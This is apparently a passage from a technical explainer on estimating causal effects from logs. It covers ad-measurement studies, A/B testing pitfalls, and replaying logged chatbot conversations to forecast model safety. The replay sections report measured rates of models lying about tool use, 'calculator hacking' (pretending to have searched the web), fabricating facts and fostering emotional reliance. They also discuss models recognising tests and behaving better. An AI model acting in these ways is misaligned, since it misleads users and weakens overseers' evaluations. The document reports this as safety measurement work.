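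### Propensity scores

A propensity score is the probability that a user sees the ad, given everything on record about that user:

e(X) = P(W = 1 | X),

where W is 1 for users who saw the ad and X stands for the recorded features. Two users with the same score may differ in age or interests. But among all users with the same score, those who saw the ad and those who did not have the same mix of recorded features on average. An analyst can therefore compare users on one number instead of thousands.

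The analyst trains a model to score how likely each user was to see the ad, then sorts users into groups with similar scores. Within each group, the analyst compares purchases by users who saw the ad with purchases by users who didn't. The analyst then averages the differences, weighting each group by its share of the people who saw the ad. This invented example has only two groups.

| | Score of 20% | Score of 80% |
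|---|---|---|
| Users who saw the ad | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Users who did not | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Purchase rate with the ad | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Purchase rate without it | 1.0% | 4.0% |

People who saw the ad bought at a rate of 3.76%, and people who didn't see it bought at a rate of 1.6%, so a plain comparison gives a lift of 135%. Within the groups, the differences are 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, and their weighted average is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36 points. Without the ad, the people who saw it would have bought at a rate of 3.4%, so the lift is about 11%.

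This is correct only if chance alone decided who saw the ad within each group. If people who already planned to buy also scrolled further, and the log doesn't record their plans, some of the exaggeration remains.

### Double machine learning

Double machine learning adds a second model, whose output g(X) is the predicted probability that a user with features X buys without seeing the ad.

The analyst splits the users at random into, say, three parts and trains both models on two of them. In the third part, the analyst subtracts g(X) from the actual outcome of each person who saw the ad. If the predictions were right, the average difference would be the effect.

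The next step corrects for errors in the predictions. People who did not see the ad show how far off g is, and the analyst weights each of them by e(X) ÷ (1 − e(X)), so that together they resemble the people who did see it. With N₁ for the number who saw the ad,

effect = (1/N₁) × Σ [W × (Y − g(X)) − (1 − W) × (e(X) ÷ (1 − e(X))) × (Y − g(X))].

The analyst repeats this with each part in turn and averages the results. Keeping the parts separate prevents a model from doing well merely by memorising the outcomes of the same users.

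Suppose g wrongly predicts 3.5% instead of 4% for the second group in the example. The first step then gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 points. The 2,000 people in that group who did not see the ad bought 0.5 points more often than predicted, and each has a weight of 4, so the correction is 8,000 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4 points. Subtracting it gives the right answer, 0.36 points. The method can therefore tolerate an error in one model if the other is accurate, but it can't correct for a feature missing from both.

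### How far off the estimates were

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested both methods on 563 Facebook experiments. Some experiments tested several versions of a campaign, and most measured several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons. The models used more than 5,000 features, including users' interests, their recent activity, and Facebook's prediction of how likely each person was to respond to the ad. The table gives the median lifts.

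| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than an unadjusted comparison did in about four-fifths of cases. But its estimate still differed significantly from the experiment's in three-quarters of cases.

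The study of 15 campaigns found more extreme errors. One campaign reached only 6.6% of its test group and had a true lift of 2.4%, but every adjusted estimate was at least 1,306%. In another, the true lift was also 2.4% and most adjusted estimates were negative, so an analyst can't assume that the truth is lower than the estimate. The usual check for a good match would not have revealed these errors, because after matching, the people who saw an ad and those who did not were similar on the recorded features in every study.

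Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether an ad wins an auction depends on rival bids, the advertiser's remaining budget, and predictions that Facebook updates throughout the campaign. Platforms hold billions of auctions a day and typically don't keep all these details. For the campaign that reached 6.6% of its test group, Gordon and colleagues calculated that the missing information would have needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all the recorded data. Another researcher, Tunuguntla, built a bidding system that recorded every bid, and used those records to recover an experiment's result accurately.

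### A closer match for shared links

Facebook data have also given much better results. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) examines whether people share a link because a friend has shared it. In the experiment, Facebook randomly withheld a small percentage of friends' shares from users' feeds.

| Method | How many times as likely users were to share a link after seeing a friend share it |
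|---|---|
| Experiment | 6.8 |
| No adjustment | 28.5 |
| Age and gender, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
| All recorded features, including past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 |

Adjusting only for age and gender left the estimate more than three times as large as the experimental one. Adjusting for one closely related past behaviour removed most of the bias, probably because that behaviour measures the interest that leads people both to see such links and to share them. The final estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's. Eckles and Bakshy warn that the method may do worse for rare or new behaviours, which have little history to adjust for.

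This result also looks better because the true effect is large. An estimate of 7.4 is about 10% above 6.8, which hardly matters for an effect of that size, but the same relative error would turn an ad's true lift of 5% into about 15%.

### What carries over to language models

There are good reasons to expect better results from language model logs. When a router chooses the model, the choice may depend mostly on the prompt, which the log can store in full. If the company also records the router's other inputs, the analyst knows what determined the choice, whereas the advertising logs lacked the rival bids. A user's earlier conversations on the same subject could serve the same purpose as past sharing did for links.

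But a prompt doesn't reveal everything about the person who wrote it. A nurse and someone planning to hurt themselves might ask the same question about painkillers. If people in distress tend to choose a warmer personality for the chatbot, adjusting for the prompt removes only part of the bias. Another problem arises if a router follows the prompt so strictly that similar queries never reach different models. The ad auctions, by contrast, had plenty of chance variation, for example in when people happened to open Facebook.

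Both advertising studies found smaller errors when the outcome was uncommon without the ad. For example, people rarely find a campaign's registration page on their own, so selection causes little bias in the estimated effect. Similarly, Thai characters would rarely appear in English answers without a fault, so an analyst could with some confidence attribute the ones in Claude's answers to a fault. Loneliness is common whether or not people use a chatbot, so logs are much weaker evidence about its cause.

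A large effect in the log is reassuring, but it doesn't prove causation. The median errors in *Close Enough?* are far too small to produce a ratio like the 78 found for goblins. But in the campaign that reached 6.6% of its test group, adjusted estimates implied that seeing the ad made people at least 14 times as likely to buy, when the true ratio was 1.02. The goblin ratio could be inflated in the same way, because the Nerdy personality accounted for an even smaller share of ChatGPT's responses and its users had chosen it themselves.

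*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) uses each past experiment as one training example for a model that predicts a new campaign's effect from the campaign's features. An AI company with hundreds of A/B tests could try this for common outcomes, but it would probably have few informative experiments on rare harms.

### Sample ratio mismatch

An experiment can give the wrong answer if records are missing from its analysis. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on MSN, the company's news site, that increased the number of rotating picture cards from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall because some users clicked through the additional cards so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. Restoring those users showed that the new version had clearly increased engagement.

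The warning sign was a sample ratio mismatch, meaning that the numbers of users on record in the two groups differed from the planned split by more than chance would explain. The standard check is a chi-squared test. If O is the number of users on record in a group and E is the number expected from the planned split,

χ² = (O_A − E_A)² ÷ E_A + (O_B − E_B)² ÷ E_B.

Suppose a company plans an even split and has records of 502,000 users in group A and 498,000 in group B. Then χ² = 2,000² ÷ 500,000 + 2,000² ÷ 500,000 = 16. Chance would produce a value at least that high about once in 16,000 experiments. Microsoft investigates when this probability is below 0.0005, which for two groups means a χ² above about 12.1. With 5,020 and 4,980 users, the proportions are the same but χ² is only 0.16, well below that threshold.

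About 6% of Microsoft's A/B tests had a mismatch. Gordon and colleagues ran a similar check on the Facebook experiments and found no more small p-values than chance would produce. This supports using those experiments as the benchmark.

Counting users can miss the loss of a particular kind of record, because a user whose record is missing may still appear in the log through other records. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a new survey screen in Skype. Ratings appeared to improve by 8%, but a bug had stopped the new version from sending poor ratings. After engineers fixed the bug and repeated the test, there was no significant difference. One remedy is to number the records of each type in sequence on the user's device, so that a gap in the numbers reveals a loss.

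Missing records can hide an effect even when both groups lose them equally. In another Skype test, more than 10% of the video records were missing and the two groups showed no difference. Gupchup and colleagues calculated what the full data might have shown if the new version had helped or harmed the missing calls, which they assumed were of poor quality. The estimated change in frozen video time ranged from a 2.5% decrease to a 2.4% increase, and they called the test inconclusive.

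### How many conversations a rare harm requires

Experiments also need enough data. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) notes that experimental results, though unbiased, can be too imprecise to settle whether an ad worked. The problem is much worse for rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate of p₁ to p₂ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

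conversations. Suppose a safeguard halves the rate of severe reality distortion from 0.077%, the rate that Anthropic reported for Claude. Detecting this takes about 61,000 conversations per group, which is easy for a large service. For a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10 million, it takes about 470 million. At a million conversations a day in each group, the test would last more than 15 months.

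For any rare harm, the formula for a halving simplifies to about 47 ÷ p₁. The experiment therefore has to run until it has produced about 47 harmful conversations without the safeguard and 24 with it.

These figures assume perfect labels. With the classifier from the Claude example, which had 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, false flags raise the requirement from 61,000 to about 242,000 conversations per group.

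Repeated conversations by the same people raise it too. Companies usually assign users, not single conversations, to a version, and a vulnerable person may have several harmful conversations. If each user has m conversations, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations by the same user. With ten conversations each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 61,000 becomes about 116,000. For a rare harm, a ρ of 0.1 means that if one of a user's conversations is harmful, each of the others has roughly a 10% chance of being harmful too.

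A sample ratio check offers almost no protection here. With 61,000 conversations expected in each group, the totals would have to differ by about 1,200 to fail the check at Microsoft's threshold. The log could lose all 47 harmful conversations from one group and still pass.

### When an experiment would cause harm

People in the control group of an advertising experiment merely miss an ad. Experiments on harmful outputs are harder to justify, even when the harm is rare. If a company suspects that a new version doubles the rate of some harm, it needs about 24 ÷ p₁ conversations per group to detect the increase, where p₁ is the old version's rate. If the rate does double, the test should produce about 24 harmful conversations with the old version and 47 with the new one. That is about 23 additional harmful conversations, whether the harm normally affects one conversation in a thousand or one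 in 10 million. This number may be acceptable for excessive flattery, but not for encouragement of suicide.

Testing a safeguard is easier to defend, because the control group receives the service that everyone already had. But if the evidence that the safeguard works is already strong, the experiment withholds protection from half of the users to measure the effect more precisely. Medical researchers usually require uncertainty about which treatment is better, as well as participants' informed consent, whereas users in an ordinary A/B test may not know they are in one.

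Companies can limit the damage by reviewing the results at planned points and stopping early if one version is clearly worse. Each review needs a stricter significance threshold than 5% to keep false alarms rare. If a company can't release a repair to everyone at once, it can randomise the order in which regions receive it, then use the unavoidable delay to compare regions that have the repair with those still waiting.

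A company can also measure a milder, more common outcome. In Anthropic's data, about one conversation in 245 had moderate potential for reality distortion, and a test would need only about 11,500 conversations per group to detect a halving of that rate. But a safeguard might reduce moderate cases and leave severe ones unchanged. The test would then show a good result on the wrong outcome, as OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o did.

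## Replaying logged conversations with a different model

An A/B test of a risky change exposes some users to the harm the company wants to measure. Replay avoids this by having a different model respond to stored conversations without showing users the new responses. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation and now uses it in safety reviews before releasing a model.

### An experiment on stored conversations

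To replay a conversation, an analyst picks one of the user's messages at random and keeps the text up to and including that message (the prefix). The new model writes the next response, and a classifier labels it. If the old model responds to the same prefixes, both models face identical requests, so users' interests or tastes can't explain a difference between the models' harm rates.

Replaying the conversations through both models is safer than comparing the new model's replayed responses with the old model's logged ones, because replay seldom reproduces the live service exactly. If harmful responses are a third less common in replay than in live use, whichever model writes them, two replayed models still show the right ratio of harmful response rates, but comparing replayed responses with logged ones would show a drop of a third even if the models were identical.

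Replaying a logged request with a different model can reveal both potential outcomes when the outcome is a property of the response, such as whether it recommends a dangerous dose. The log alone records only one of them. If the outcome is what the user does next, replay can't show how the user would have reacted to the new response, because the user never saw it.

### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 behaviours, from hateful content to invented facts, and used GPT-5 Thinking to label one response per conversation. They then labelled live traffic with the same instructions to check the forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They fixed the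 GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live results but after the model's release, because they had improved the replay software in the meantime.

Replay predicted more accurately than a set of difficult prompts whether disallowed content would become more or less common. OpenAI uses these prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, to test for nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, replay was right in 84% of the cases with a change that large.

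The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to extremist content, which accounts for three of the 13 cases. The difficult prompts elicited no extremist content from any model, so they gave no prediction and were counted as wrong. Replay was right all three times, but on very little evidence. For example, a forecast rise from 0.7 to 1.3 extremist responses per 100,000 is about one extra response in 200,000. Without these three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven.

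It was harder to forecast how common a behaviour would be. The table shows five of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

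Overall, replay did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). It correctly forecast a threefold rise in false claims about tools, but its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were much too low. Replay had originally looked better (p = 0.20) because GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7.

Replay was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This would be more useful if a company knew before a release which rates would change.

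### The error on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, replay forecast a large fall in calculator hacking, but the live rate tripled, to about 21 times the forecast.

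Two kinds of mismatch can cause such an error. The replay environment may differ from the live service, for example in its tools or in the software that generates responses. The prefixes may also be unrepresentative, because they come from people who were using GPT-5.2 and contain that model's earlier responses. The researchers separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Then

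forecast error = prefix error × environment error,

where

- prefix error = (replayed rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes) ÷ (replayed rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes)
- environment error = (replayed rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) ÷ (live rate).

With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 of the error in the calculator hacking forecast, and the environment must explain the remaining factor of at least eight. Errors from the two sources can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment was realistic.

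The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed responses and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed it, but they don't test in the paper whether the fix improves the ChatGPT forecasts. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. An analyst can probably reduce the prefix error by using only the most recent conversations.

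Replay would also give misleading results if models recognised it as a test and behaved better than usual. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of live conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate, so replay is much less recognisable as a test than ordinary evaluations are.

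AI agents are harder to replay because they change things outside the conversation. If an agent deletes a file, for example, the replay has to include that file. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage that the company is trying to forecast. A separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

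A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5% when it had all of it, about as often as if it had been guessing. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge could have shared the simulator's blind spots and been too easy to fool. Replaying GPT-5.4 in this environment gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, which is more reassuring than the judge's results.

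### Whose conversations the company replays

Replay has the same gaps as the log it draws on. The ChatGPT forecasts left out Temporary Chats, business and API customers, OpenAI employees, coding sessions in Codex, and users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. For technical reasons they also left out conversations with file attachments, so the forecasts would miss a fault that appears only when people upload documents.

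OpenAI points out that outside researchers usually have no access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Kireyev used to study refusals. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

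That is useful for an outsider with no better data, but too weak to settle a close comparison. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, so it may work less well for other companies' models. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's classifier used to detect behaviours such as deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for those behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the increase was not statistically significant.

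### Later turns

Each replay produces only one new response, and the earlier responses in the prefix come from the old model, so replay can miss a fault that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a new model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time after the old model's cautious replies, but 0.5% of the time after its own warmer ones. Replay would give a rate of 0.1%. In a live ten-turn conversation, the new model would respond to its own earlier replies in every turn after the first. If the first turn's rate is also 0.1%, the average rate across the ten turns is 0.46%.

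This effect was limited for GPT-5.4, since replaying the model on its own prefixes changed no rate by more than about 2.5-fold. In the researchers' early trials, simulating several turns also brought no meaningful gain. But these results come from models that resemble one another, and even a 2.5-fold error is large if the harm is severe. Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages unhealthy dependence, seems especially likely to build up over many turns, and its rate in deployment was three times the forecast.

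### Adding a small experiment

Replay alone can't show how users would react to the new responses, but a company can combine it with a small live experiment. Jin and Syrgkanis work out when this combination identifies a model's effect on an outcome such as satisfaction.

Suppose half of the people who ask for a summary prefer short ones and half prefer long ones. The table gives the share who are satisfied.

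| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer short summaries | 80% | 50% |
| Users who prefer long summaries | 70% | 90% |
| All users | 75% | 70% |

Model A writes a short summary 80% of the time and model B 20% of the time. Across all users, short summaries would satisfy 75% and longer ones 70%. If everyone used A, 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 70% = 74% would be satisfied. If everyone used B, the figure would be 71%. But users choose which model to use, and 80% of A's users prefer short summaries, compared with 20% of B's. In the log, 74% of A's users and 80% of B's are satisfied, so B looks better even though A would satisfy more people if everyone used it.

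Replay shows how often each model writes a short summary, but the analyst still has to score the summaries. Scores from the log are unreliable because most short summaries went to people who like them. The log scores are 76.8% for short summaries and 77.2% for long ones, while a randomised experiment, which sends both kinds to the same mix of users, gives the correct scores of 75% and 70%.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
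|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the log | 74% | 80% |
| Replay, with scores from the log | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Replay, with scores from the experiment | 74% | 71% |

The experiment could also compare the two models without replay, but less precisely. With 200 users per model, the difference in average satisfaction has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. With replay, each rating of a short summary helps evaluate both models, whichever one wrote the summary. If users' satisfaction depends only on length and the replay is large, the standard error falls to 2.7 points.

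### The formula and its assumptions

Let X be the request and everything else the model receives, U the user's unrecorded traits, A the model, M its output and Y the user's rating. Jin and Syrgkanis draw the causal relationships as a graph. U influences A and Y, because a user's taste affects both which model they choose and how they rate its output. A influences M, and M influences Y. X may influence A, M and Y. There is no arrow from U to M, because the model doesn't receive the user's unrecorded traits, and no direct arrow from A to Y, because the user judges only the output.

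Let r(x, m) be the average rating in the experiment for output m in response to request x. Then

E[Y(a) | X = x] = Σₘ P(M = m | X = x, A = a) × r(x, m).

Replay gives the probability of each output, and the experiment gives its score. The probability-weighted average score over all requests is E[Y(a)], the satisfaction rate if everyone used model a. This result depends on five assumptions.

- Chance alone decides which model each user in the experiment gets.
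- Replay produces each output as often as the live model would, and the experiment includes outputs of the same kinds.
- A given user would rate a given output in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a full release.
- Once the request and the model are fixed, the output doesn't depend on the user's unrecorded traits.
- The requests in the experiment represent the ones that the company cares about.

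The forecast for calculator hacking failed because replay did not match the live model, which violates the second assumption. The graph also assumes that A does not directly affect Y, since it has no arrow from A to Y. That would be wrong if users could see the model's name, or if one model were noticeably slower.

The proof has four steps.

1. In the experiment, the model is unrelated to the user's traits because of the random assignment, and the output depends only on the request, the model and chance. Among people with the same request, those who receive a short summary are therefore the same mix of users as those who receive a long one. This means that r(x, m) is an average over the same mix for every output.
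2. Users rate outputs in the same way after a full release, so r(x, m) would still be the right score if everyone used model a.
3. Replay shows how often model a produces each output. Multiplying these probabilities by the scores and adding up the results gives the average rating for request x.
4. The experiment's requests are representative, so averaging over them gives E[Y(a)].

Two summaries are almost never identical, so the experiment can't provide a rating for every output that appears in replay. The analyst has to fit a statistical model that predicts ratings from features of the text, and the model's errors add to the uncertainty.

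### What the log adds

The proof doesn't use the log, and a bigger log would only make the log's misleading scores of 76.8% and 77.2% more precise. Once there is experimental data, however, the log can make the estimate more accurate, because a large sample with a small bias may be closer to the truth than a small unbiased one.

Suppose the experiment's estimate has standard error s, and the log is so large that its only error is a bias b. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the log a weight of

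s² ÷ (s² + b²).

In the summary example, the experiment alone has a typical error s of 4.5 points. In the log, A appears six points behind when it is really three ahead, so the log's bias b is nine points. The log should then get a weight of 20%, which reduces the typical error only to 4.0 points. If the bias were two points, the log should get a weight of 84%, and the typical error would fall to 1.8 points. The analyst can learn about b only by comparing the log with the experiment.

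Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using the log. One, called CVCI, fits a single model of ratings to both the log and the experiment, and chooses the log's weight by checking predictions against held-out data from the experiment.

In the first benchmark, 20 systems summarised 48 news articles, and a language model scored the summaries. The researchers drew simulated logs and experiments from these scored summaries. They measured regret, the average loss in score from not recommending the best system for each article. The table gives results from one version of the scoring, on a scale from 0 to 1.

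| Method | 2,000 log records, 20 experimental ratings | 20,000 log records, 200 experimental ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0118 |
| Both (CVCI) | 0.0128 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 experimental ratings, but with 200 the experiment did as well on its own. These differences are small compared with chance variation. For example, the experiment-only method never uses the log, yet with 20 ratings its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in the runs with the larger one. The log alone also did well, which suggests that the simulated confounding did little damage here, though confounding from real users' choices could do more.

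The second benchmark used AI-written fixes for real software problems and varied the definition of a good fix. One method first learned from the log which features of a fix tend to matter, such as its size and how much code it touches, then used 100 experimental ratings to score them. It was among the best methods when the definition ignored whether the fix worked, and it kept its advantage until correctness carried about a quarter of the possible weight. At full weight, its regret was about 0.04 higher than that of the better of two methods that learned directly from logged outcomes. The recorded features explained 35% of the variation in scores when the definition ignored correctness, but only 8% at full weight. Similarly, a chatbot log with many labels for tone and few for accuracy would help little in a study of wrong medical advice.

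The benchmarks compare ways of using a log, but they can't test whether the five assumptions hold in a real service because neither involved live users. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any decision with a live randomised test.

### Memory and longer conversations

The assumption that the output doesn't depend on the user's unrecorded traits is reasonable for a single request if the model receives no other information about the user. It fails if the service also gives the model stored information about the user that the log omits.

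Suppose both models in the summary example have access to a stored note of each user's preference and always follow it. Everyone gets the summary length they prefer, so 85% are satisfied with either model. In the experiment, short summaries now go only to people who prefer them, and 80% of those people are satisfied, compared with 90% of people who get long ones. If the replay omits the stored notes, A again writes 80% short summaries and B 20%. The formula then gives 82% for A and 88% for B, even though both satisfy users equally well. Logging the notes and including them in the replay would solve this problem.

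Longer conversations are harder to replay. A user's second message depends on the first response and on traits that the log doesn't record, and the model then responds to that message, so later turns reflect both the user and the model. Replay can still show how a model answers a fixed prefix, but it can't show which prefixes would have arisen if users had been talking to that model from the start. A company could use another language model to imitate users, but it would then have to show that the imitation reacts as real people do. A live experiment that assigns each user to one model for whole conversations avoids this problem.

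### Logging the response that the user did not see

A service can also learn about users' reactions from the random variation in a model's responses. Kireyev used this variation to study refusals, but had to assume that similar prompts were equally likely to be refused. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows that a service can avoid such an assumption by also recording a response it could have shown instead. In the simplest case, the service generates two responses, shows one at random and stores both.

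Suppose a company wants to know whether warm responses make users continue a conversation. Half of the requests are emotional. The model answers 80% of these warmly, and 60% of the users continue whatever the tone. The other half are about homework. The model answers 20% of these warmly, and 30% of the users continue, again whatever the tone. In an ordinary log, 54% of users continue after a warm response and 36% after a plain one, although warmth has no effect.

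The analyst should instead use only the requests for which one response was warm and the other plain. Let V be 1 if the user saw a warm response, and let V′ be 1 if the unseen response was warm. The estimated effect is

E[Y | V = 1, V′ = 0] − E[Y | V = 0, V′ = 1].

For both kinds of request, the chance of seeing a warm response and missing a plain one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Both groups therefore contain equal numbers of emotional and homework requests, and 45% of each group continue. The estimate is correctly zero, and the analyst doesn't need to know which requests were emotional to get it.

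If the service was more likely to show one response than the other, it must also log the relative probability so the analyst can weight the records, as with sampled traces. When that probability is missing, Athey and colleagues estimate it by replaying the request many times. They also suggest checking whether replay matches the live service. For example, among requests that get a warm response in 70% of replays, about 70% of the original responses should be warm.

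The estimate includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany warmth. If warm responses are also longer, it measures the combined effect of warmth and length. That is useful to a company deciding whether to make its model's responses more like its existing warm ones, but it doesn't show that warmth itself is the cause.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Replay needs a large sample to find a rare harm. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 10 million would probably not appear in a replay of a million. Regenerating a response many times helps only if the harm is common enough. If the harm occurred in one in 10,000 responses, 500 responses would contain no harmful one 95% of the time.

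Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the number of responses. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, let that version respond, and correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often. Let p(m) be the probability that the original model would write response m, q(m) the probability that the unsafe version would, and h(m) = 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k responses from the unsafe version,

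estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ [p(mᵢ) ÷ q(mᵢ)] × h(mᵢ).

A harmful response that the unsafe version of the model is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the original counts as one thousandth of a case. This weighting gives the right answer on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the original can. But the estimate can be unreliable if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harm that the original does, because most samples would miss those responses and the few that appeared would have very large weights. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two versions and by letting the original model finish responses that the unsafe one has begun.

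In tests on small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The estimates also depended heavily on a request's exact wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after a rephrasing that kept the meaning.

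The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies have for their own models but outsiders usually don't. It also relies on a classifier to recognise harm, and so far the researchers have tested it only on single requests from fixed lists. Whether it helps a company that replays its logs depends on why harmful responses are rare. If every prefix has a one-in-10-million chance of producing a harmful response, importance sampling could make that chance measurable. If a single prefix in 10 million always produces one, the company has to find that prefix first, and it may be in a conversation missing from the log.
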